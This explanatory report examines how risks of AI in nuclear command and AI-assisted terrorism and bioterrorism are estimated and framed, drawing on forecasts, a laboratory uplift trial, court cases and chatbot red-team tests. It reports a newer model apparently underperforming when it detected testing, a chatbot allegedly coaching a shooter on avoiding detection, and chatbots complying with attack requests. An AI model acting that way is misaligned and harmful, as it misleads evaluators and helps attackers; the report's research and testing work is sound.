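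With only minutes to decide, leaders may choose the first option they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, advisers made many of their most dangerous proposals in the first days, and the American government dropped them after longer discussion. A president with eight minutes would not have the safeguard of long deliberation, even if the warning were accurate and the advice sound.

Supporters of AI in nuclear command hope that faster analysis of information will give leaders more time. The workshop's participants objected that faster analysis can encourage faster decisions and speed up the whole conflict. They also pointed out that governments can gain time without AI, for example by changing their plans. A country that gave up any plan to launch before enemy missiles land would not have to decide within minutes.

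AI is already speeding up conventional war. In the war against Iran, the United States reportedly used AI to give commanders targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a country fearing a rapid conventional defeat may be more tempted to automate its nuclear weapons.

### Fear for hidden weapons

A government can safely wait to find out whether an alarm is false only if enough of its weapons would survive a real attack. To keep weapons survivable, Russia relies on mobile missile launchers, and China increasingly on submarines and bombers. AI could make such weapons easier to find by combining satellite images with data from other sensors. Underwater drones, together with AI models of how sound travels through the ocean, might make submarines easier to find.

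Russia and China have long feared what strategists call a "splendid strike", in which the United States would destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons with precise conventional ones and use missile defences against the rest. With its own nuclear weapons still intact, the United States could dictate terms. If AI made such a strike look feasible, a country that feared one might conclude in a crisis that it had to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. It might also move its launchers or put its forces on alert, which the other side could mistake for preparations to attack.

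The main safeguard is the difficulty of finding all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 20 mobile launchers, it has only a 36% chance of destroying them all (0.95²⁰), and one surviving launcher could destroy a city. The chances are probably not independent, however, because a breakthrough in tracking could expose many launchers together. The defender can also use AI, for example to predict where the attacker will search.

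Fear of a rival's AI may be enough to cause a crisis. Governments can't judge how good a rival's AI is as easily as they can count its missiles. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers and missiles than it did, and similar mistakes about AI seem at least as likely. A government might also wrongly assume that a rival's early-warning system was connected to an automatic launcher, and then treat every exercise or software test as a threat.

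The danger from AI that helps find enemy submarines is hard to remove by agreement. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that any president would ask the Navy to stop getting better at finding them. Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons would not help either, because an AI system that searches for submarines need not be part of nuclear command.

### How people choose without AI

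People can also make poor decisions about nuclear weapons without machines. In the Iran war experiment in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, expected deaths of American soldiers affected support for a strike more than expected deaths of Iranian civilians did. When the number of expected American deaths was unspecified, 13.8% supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 14.8% supported one that would kill 2 million. When 40,000 American deaths were expected, support was 50% and 35.9%, respectively.

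Although one strike would kill 20 times as many people as the other, the two had about the same support until expected American deaths reached 8,000. More than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers. Paul Slovic and his colleagues attribute this partly to psychic numbing.

Comparing the two strikes also changed participants' choices. Among those who first considered only the larger strike, 27.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. When the researchers added the smaller strike as an option, support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40.0%. Much of that rise may be reasonable, since someone can consistently accept a strike that kills 100,000 people and reject one that kills 2 million. The other half of the sample, who considered the smaller strike first, provides better evidence of a framing effect. When they were given the same three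 options, only 32.2% chose a nuclear strike, so the order in which people saw the options made a difference of almost eight percentage points.

These were ordinary Americans answering an online survey, but officials pay attention to what the public thinks. In another experiment, 103 British MPs and more than 800 American and British government employees in policy roles imagined advising their leader after an Iranian chemical attack had killed thousands of soldiers and civilians. They could recommend a nuclear or a conventional response. Some read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response to such an attack, and others read that 81% opposed it.

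| Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British MPs | 19% | 35% |

The effect on MPs just missed statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. Public opinion mattered less in the scenario of retaliation for a North Korean nuclear attack, where it significantly changed only the advice of British government employees. All three groups also thought India was more likely to use nuclear weapons against Pakistan when the Indian public was in favour.

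The government employees were not senior nuclear advisers, and nobody could conduct a poll in the few minutes after a missile warning. But leaders would know of earlier polls, as they did in the Iran scenario, so the way pollsters and journalists describe a nuclear strike could influence officials' advice long before a crisis begins.

### Is a human decision-maker enough?

A human decision-maker reduces the danger of an AI error only by rejecting it. In the simulation based on Petrov's alarm, about 9% of people who had seen the AI fail acted on its false recommendation, compared with 31% of those who had always found it reliable. If real officers behaved like the first group, a false recommendation would be about 11 times less likely to lead to a launch than if the machine decided alone, but only about three times less likely if they behaved like the second. Nobody knows the true rates, and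 a rule that a person must decide does not ensure that the person would reject a false recommendation.

Adding people helps only if they have separate sources of information. Two officers who read the same AI summary may make the same mistake. A second AI system may not be a good check either. When researchers ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the same simulation ten times each, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times after the false advice, and neither launched without it. Both models are long out of date, but the result shows how one system's error can spread to another.

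Better preparation could make human control more effective. The simulation results suggest that letting officers see AI fail during training could help, and the West Point results suggest that military education may help too, although neither study tested people who would handle a real warning. The Federation of American Scientists recommends keeping AI away from launch authority and checking whether a simpler change would achieve the same benefit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind.

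Slovic and his colleagues argue that no single person should have the authority to order a nuclear strike. They also want leaders always to have real non-nuclear options and advisers to have time to object. These rules would guard against human errors as well as AI ones, but they are hardest to follow when a warning leaves only a few minutes. They would also do little about the fear of losing hidden weapons, which could still lead a group of careful, well-informed people to decide that striking first was safer.

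## Forecasts and a laboratory trial of AI-assisted bioterrorism

Unlike an accidental nuclear war, bioterrorism requires someone who wants to cause mass deaths. Estimates of the risk depend partly on how much skill AI could give that person. In two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3% a year. One forecast was that AI could raise it to 1.5%, which was publicized in a headline about pandemics becoming five times more likely. A later laboratory trial found that AI helped novices much less than forecasters had expected.

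### From would-be attackers to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models the threat of a lone attacker or a very small group making a virus and releasing it to cause an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths. The model leaves out governments, larger terrorist groups and other kinds of biological weapon, such as anthrax.

Righetti calculates the chance of such an epidemic by multiplying several factors. The first is the number of people who could afford the attempt. The next are the share of them who could make a virus, the share of those who could also get past the practical obstacles and the police, and how many would want to try. The last is the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic. Righetti estimates most of these factors separately for three groups, first without advanced AI help and then with it.

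| Group | People with enough money | Share able to make a known virus | Would try each year, per million able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% with AI | 0.3, unchanged with AI |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

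Without AI, 20% of the 150,000 biologists, or 30,000 people, could make a virus. About two-thirds of them, or 20,000, would get past the obstacles and the police. (Righetti's summary tables label this factor as the share who would be stopped, but the totals for biologists fit only if it is the share who get through.) At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, these biologists would make one attempt about every 170 years. Adding the other two groups brings the chance of an attack to about 1% a year. Righetti thinks one attack in five would become an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is roughly 0.2% a year. The published figure, 0.15%, comes from randomly sampling each factor's range.

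Righetti then supposes that AI passes two thresholds: in a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of security experts rates the attack plans it helps graduates write as satisfactory. Under these assumptions, with no new safeguards, the chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. Most of the increase comes from the science graduates, because there are so many of them.

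Part of the rise comes from more frequent attempts rather than greater skill. Righetti assumes that more people would try if they thought they could succeed, and so doubles the rate of attempts for everyone except the biologists. By the central values in the table, this doubling accounts for nearly half of the increase, although Righetti rates the evidence on people's willingness to try as low. The effects of skill and willingness also multiply. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' success rate rose, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rose, to one attempt per million. If both rose, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

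Publicity could therefore affect the risk. Righetti notes that media coverage might encourage epidemic terrorism, as some studies suggest it encourages suicides and public shootings. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, since the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

Righetti also multiplies the yearly chance by the likely number of deaths, about 2.5 million per epidemic. AI assistance raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti values the additional 12,000 at about $100 billion. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would be about 50,000 a year. These averages may mislead readers because the deaths would be concentrated in rare years, unlike deaths from road accidents. Even with AI's help, about 99 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic, but the remaining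 one could bring a disaster on the scale of a major pandemic.

The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI's help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. They had read a draft containing Righetti's own figures, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Among the specialists alone, the median tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, compared with about a sevenfold rise in Righetti's estimate.

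### A forecast with a condition

From December 2024 to February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger group of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, none of whom had seen Righetti's estimates (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). The institute asked them about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, ten times Righetti's threshold. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year.

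The researchers then asked how this estimate would change if AI reached various capabilities. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% a year if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within a few months of the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably also passed another of the thresholds, for long written answers to questions about creating biological threats.

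The experts' estimate of the risk after AI passed the test may differ from their conditional forecast of 1.5%. When they made that forecast, they were imagining a world in which AI had reached this level years earlier than they expected, and they may have assumed that such a world would have much more capable AI in general. Once AI had passed the test, they could also decide that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought.

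The experts expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. With two kinds of safeguard, it fell to 0.4%, which removed about nine-tenths of the increase (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). Developers would have to keep their most advanced models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and the law would have to require sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. These safeguards would be hard to put fully in place because some developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify.

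### The same increase in different formats

A writer can describe the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% accurately in many ways.

| Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage chance in a year | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Absolute difference | | 1.2 percentage points more |
| Relative difference | | Five times as likely |
| One chance in so many, each year | 1 in 333 | 1 in 67 |
| Chance over ten years | About 3% | About 14% |
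| Chance of no such epidemic in a year | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Expected deaths in a year, at the minimum of 100,000 per epidemic | 300 | 1,500 |

The ten-year figures (1 − 0.997¹⁰ and 1 − 0.985¹⁰) assume a constant yearly rate and independent years. "Five times as likely" leaves out the starting point, so it would also describe a rise from one in a million to five in a million. "1.2 percentage points" makes the change sound small, and a reader could miss that most of the new 1.5% yearly risk would come from AI.

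Experiments on medical and everyday risks suggest that these choices matter. In *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, Akl and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 studies and found that a treatment's benefit seemed larger and more persuasive when stated in relative rather than absolute terms. Expressing a probability as a number of people can also make it more alarming. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused, compared with 41% of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would do so.

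Longer periods can have a similar effect. In a 1978 study of seat belts by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, some participants read the tiny chance of dying on a single car journey, and others read the chance over a lifetime of driving, about 1%. Making seat belts compulsory was supported by 54% of the first group and 78% of the second. The same reasoning favours the ten-year figure for epidemics, since governments plan safeguards to last for years. But calculating that figure requires assuming that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful when AI is changing quickly.

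The consequences can be serious outside the laboratory. In 1995, British authorities warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

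None of these studies concerned AI or epidemics. Readers may respond differently to a danger they can't avoid by changing their own behaviour, so the size of the effect on beliefs about AI-assisted bioterrorism is unknown.

### "5 Times More Likely"

TIME headlined its report on the 2025 forecasts *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*, which gives only the relative increase. Readers have to open the article to find the yearly figures of 0.3% and 1.5%, the condition about the virology test, and a warning that people are bad at forecasting very rare events.

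The headline also omits the words "human-caused", which greatly changes the claim. Most pandemics have natural causes, and AI that helped terrorists would not make those more common. Suppose natural pandemics have a 2% chance of occurring each year. If the annual chance of a human-caused one rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, the chance of either kind would rise from about 2.3% to 3.5%, making pandemics about one and a half times as likely.

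"Experts predict" is inaccurate too. The experts had predicted what the risk would be if AI passed the test, which most of them thought was years away. TIME combined their forecast with a test result the experts had not seen. The article acknowledges this and notes that the Forecasting Research Institute planned to ask the same experts again, but it still opens by saying that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier.

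Other coverage relies on scenarios. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) refers to "plenty of grim scenarios", including one in which an attacker causes mass casualties with an AI-enabled bioweapon. It also reports that experts hotly debate how large the risk of laboratory disasters is. Readers can't tell from a scenario alone whether a risk is 0.3% or 15%.

### A trial with 153 novices

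In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with no training could use an AI model's knowledge in a laboratory, which the virology test doesn't show. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. Staff gave them goals and safety training, but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

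The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so refusals were less likely to hide what AI could do. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many novices completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was one person and could easily be due to chance, even though the success rate was about a fifth lower with AI.

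The trial can't show that AI was useless, either. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

There were some signs that AI helped. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through tasks they didn't finish. When the researchers combined the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility that AI was a hindrance. The researchers chose this analysis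 after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Summaries of the trial emphasise different results. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, published by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports that AI gave no significant advantage on the main measure but stresses a "positive trend" across the separate steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's account emphasises that AI was less useful than expected. Both are accurate, but people who read only one could form a different idea of the danger from people who read only the other.

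Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used AI more heavily did no better on the one task where the researchers checked this. People may therefore overestimate how much AI can help with practical work until they try it.

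### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median forecasts with the outcome.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
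|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast was that AI would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates and virologists were furthest away, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small.

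The ranking of the two groups depends on how AI's effect is measured. Superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while virologists expected it to raise the rate by only a third. The virologists were therefore closer to the truth about AI's relative effect, even though they greatly overestimated the novices. In percentage points, the two groups expected almost the same improvement (8 and 10 points).

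Forecasters in the same survey estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Laboratory accidents counted as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more.

By then AI had passed the virology test. If the earlier experts' conditional forecast had held, the new median should have been near 1.5%, and perhaps higher, because the new survey also counted large economic losses. The two surveys involved different people, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is still good reason to doubt that experts in general thought the risk had risen fivefold.

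Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The small revision makes sense, because the trial measured only one factor in the threat model. In Righetti's terms, it tested what share of novices could do the laboratory work, and found no sign of the 10-point increase that the 1.0% estimate depends on. It did not measure how many people would try to cause an epidemic, how many the police would stop, or how far an outbreak would spread.

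### What the trial left untested

The participants' success rates may be higher than a real attacker's would be. Hong and colleagues gave them a fully equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials, which an attacker would have to obtain while keeping the work secret. The researchers also simplified some tasks, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into a complete project.

Other features of the trial could make AI look less useful than it would be to an attacker. Participants could work only during study hours, for eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. A determined attacker might work longer and learn to use the models better.

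Righetti, who also worked on the trial, writes in a post for the AI-testing research organisation METR (2026) that the trial addresses only one threat model, that of a novice who wants to do laboratory work. AI might be more dangerous when used by trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. A trial with scientists would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. Righetti also notes that companies released four new leading models during the trial, and recommends running similar trials about every six months.

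### Newer models and trials

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) described an analysis of the participants' conversations with the mid-2025 models used in the trial. Those models had often given wrong advice. By 2026, newer models no longer made several of the most serious errors and coped better with badly written questions. The analysis suggests that bad advice was part of the problem, although some people had taken the trial as proof that AI can't replace hands-on skill. A trial with current models could therefore find that they help more.

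AI already helps novices a great deal with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people without biological training on a range of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tests they beat experts. The study was small, with ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with technical backgrounds. None of its tasks required laboratory work. The British government's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at advising on failed laboratory experiments.

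Experts seem to benefit from AI too. In 2026 Anthropic tested how well biologists with doctorates could write plans for hypothetical biological disasters. Their plans scored an average of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but the judges considered none of them fully workable. The test covered only written plans, so it doesn't show what the biologists could have done in practice.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls the evidence on biological uplift across generations of models "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". One newer model appeared to help less than expected, possibly because it detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) is about the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and the real-world risk.

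Forecasters expect only slow improvement among novices. After seeing the trial's results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. These predictions could easily be too low, since forecasters failed to foresee how soon AI would match the virologists.

Parry and colleagues also asked how a more worrying result would change the risk estimate. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success would only about double the estimated risk, presumably because most people who gain the skill would never want to start an epidemic.

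## Recorded terrorist use of chatbots and the warnings about it

Attackers have already consulted chatbots, but no known case resembles the epidemics that biosecurity forecasters worry about. The attackers used cars, guns, knives and home-made explosives, all of which terrorists used long before AI. Police and prosecutors have often found that an attacker asked a chatbot for help, but they have rarely said whether the attack would have failed, or done less harm, without it.

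### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel, according to Fortune (2025). Sheriff Kevin McMahill said the following week that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he asked it about explosives, fireworks and buying a phone anonymously. McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer".

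The outcome gives that description little support. McMahill himself thought Livelsberger had probably planned a more damaging attack, and that the vehicle's steel sides had absorbed much of the force. In a statement published by Scripps News, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given only information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. OpenAI had an interest in saying this, but if it is true, the chatbot may have saved Livelsberger some searching without giving him any information he couldn't have found elsewhere. As a Special Forces soldier, he also probably knew more about explosives than most people. McMahill may have meant that AI changes how attackers do their research, which is a weaker claim than that it changes how much damage they can do.

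On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes records of Bartkus using an AI chat application in January, almost four months before the attack, to research how to make powerful explosions. Three days after that research, Daniel Park, who shared his extremist views, came to stay with him for two weeks. Prosecutors alleged that Park had sent Bartkus about 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives, and that the two men ran "experiments" in a garage.

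Bartkus therefore had a supplier, a partner and months to practise, as well as a chatbot. Prosecutors did not name the AI program or describe how useful its answers were. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) reports that investigators could not conclusively establish that the bomb contained the chemical Park had supplied. Bartkus had asked the AI about the same chemical, so the link between his questions and the bomb is also unproven. Park died in custody in June 2025, and no trial tested the evidence against him. The headline of CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) attributes the AI use to both men, but the Justice Department's statement mentions only Bartkus's records.

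### Later attacks and plots

In some cases the attacker needed no technical help. The Jerusalem Post reports that an Israeli teenager allegedly discussed methods with ChatGPT before raising a knife towards an officer at a police station in March 2025. Two months later a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after using ChatGPT to help write a manifesto, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026).

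The deadliest terrorist attack among these cases is the car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least 11 people. India's National Investigation Agency alleges that one of the accused, whom it describes as the engineer of an al-Qaeda offshoot, used ChatGPT to research rocket-borne bombs and then tested some in a forest. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) summarises the allegations. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) treats the attack as AI-assisted. But the bomb that killed people was in a car, and the reported questions were about rockets. The group clearly used AI while preparing for violence, but it is much less clear whether AI contributed to this explosion.

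The most serious allegations concern a school shooting that doesn't clearly count as terrorism. In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had closed her account eight months earlier because she had discussed gun violence, but she opened another. According to AP's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), chat logs quoted in a court filing show that she told ChatGPT about the ban and that it coached her on avoiding detection in future. The family of a wounded child is suing OpenAI. ASIS International reports that the family also alleges that the chatbot acted as her confidant and that OpenAI knew of her planning but did nothing.

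No court has ruled on these claims. If they are accurate, AI encouraged an attacker and helped her hide, and tests of weapons knowledge would miss both. OpenAI noticed the danger and closed her account, but she regained access. The government of British Columbia plans to sue the company for not reporting her activity.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), a paper from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in the Netherlands, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It begins with the case of a teenager whom Canadian police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI.

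The number of plots involving AI can rise without AI causing more terrorism. If extremists hatch 100 plots every year, and the share in which they consult a chatbot rises from 2% to 40% because chatbots have become common, the count rises from two to 40 even if AI caused none of the plots. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects more attacks to involve AI, but that AI is unlikely to make attacks more successful or much more numerous.

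The count could also be too low. Security agencies often keep such details secret, and investigators may never learn about conversations on a deleted account or with a model running on a private computer. They are also unlikely to hear of people who gave up after a chatbot refused, so the cases are weak evidence of how well refusals work.

### How organised groups use AI

For most of the past three or four years, groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda have used AI mainly for propaganda. They have made videos, memes, podcasts and disinformation to spread among supporters and attract new ones. An Islamic State publication issued guidance on AI in 2025. Researchers at Moonshot, which counters online threats, found extremists on Telegram sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

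Recruitment is harder to study than propaganda, because someone who sees an AI-made video and later joins a group might have joined anyway. Emily Klein of Moonshot told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists, but she thinks it can speed up radicalisation by agreeing with people's grievances. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, quotes a warning from Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism laws for the British government, that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic". Hall points to the popularity of sex chatbots, which shows that people form attachments to chatbots but not that such attachments lead to violence.

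The best evidence that terrorists use AI for more than propaganda comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. They described using AI to plan attacks, repair weapons and improve explosives. According to ADF Magazine, Juelich found that the groups had "institutionalized" AI through special units and internal training. Some former members said their group had previously considered weapons that could cause mass casualties, but Juelich concluded that its use of AI "remains conventional".

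These interviews are good evidence that the groups use and value AI, but weaker evidence of how much it helps them. Users can overestimate the help, as novices in the laboratory trial seem to have done at first. The Decoder reports that fighters from these groups used AI to learn a motorcycle stunt from a film so they could jump over trenches, and that eighteen died in training and eight made the jump.

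The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that terrorists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, and easy to obtain and hide, a theory Broekaret and Clarke discuss in a paper on Islamic State and AI. Chatbots fit this description almost perfectly, but biological weapons do not, even if a chatbot can explain parts of the work. The theory therefore roughly predicts the widespread use of AI for familiar kinds of violence that investigators have found so far.

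### What tests of chatbots measure

Several organisations have tested chatbots by posing as attackers. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, published results from more than 2,300 requests to 27 AI models. It judged that an attacker could use 32% of the responses. The share rose to 42% when researchers said they were asking for research purposes. Models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining guns. Open models whose safety controls had been removed complied with almost every request.

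DW's introduction changed this to about one-third of *chatbots*, and ICCT made a similar change. The difference is important because the benchmark suggests that most models help some of the time, so an attacker who meets a refusal could rephrase the question or try another chatbot. If a third of models always helped and the rest always refused, companies could copy the safer models.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN reported a much higher rate. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and found that ten chatbots enabled it 75% of the time on average and discouraged it in 12% of cases. Claude and Snapchat's My AI persistently refused. Another chatbot's reply became the title of the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* The two studies used different questions, models and definitions of help, so the 32% and 75% rates don't contradict each other.

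Tech Against Terrorism calls its findings "uplift", but it had no comparison group using only a search engine, which it would have needed to measure uplift. The watchdog's director, Adam Hadley, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most of the information. He argues that AI makes the search faster and easier, and that a chatbot can act as a "bomb-making coach" by answering follow-up questions. That is plausible, and this benchmark would miss much of that help because it uses single questions.

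### How public figures and companies announce the danger

In February 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the BBC that he worried about a "bin Laden scenario", in which "some truly evil person" uses technology to harm innocent people. He also named North Korea, Iran and Russia as possible users and a biological attack as a possible use. His warning combines several threat models, since a government has laboratories and trained scientists that a lone attacker may lack, and Osama bin Laden led an organisation with money and trained members. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used knives and passenger aircraft, so the comparison shows how terrible an attack might be but very little about how AI would bring it about.

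AI companies have given more specific warnings. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model against its use in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was concerned that the model might significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to develop such weapons. Its tests could no longer clearly rule this out, though it did not claim that the model could do it. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

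In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, reported that in covert tests it had used common AI platforms to create "viable attack plans". The four chatbots were Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Planning an attack is only one part of the threat model.

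| Warning | Actor | Capability claimed | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, February 2025 | A hostile state or an "evil person" | Serious harm to innocent people, perhaps with a biological weapon | A comparison with bin Laden |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A person with basic technical education | Making or obtaining weapons of mass destruction | Company tests that could not rule it out |
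| OpenAI, July 2025 | A novice | Causing severe biological harm | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| Hall | Chatbots that promote terrorism | Radicalising users | The popularity of sex chatbots |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | A would-be attacker | Getting usable help with an attack | More than 2,300 test requests |
| GAO, November 2026 | A person misusing common chatbots | Producing a viable attack plan | Covert tests of four chatbots |

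None of these warnings included a probability of an attack. "Could" and "cannot rule out" are compatible with a chance of one in ten or one in a million. A company doesn't need a probability to justify a precaution with little downside, and waiting for proof that a model can help make a biological weapon would be reckless. But a reader who learns that a company has tightened its safeguards may conclude it has discovered a likely danger, when the company has said that it is unsure.

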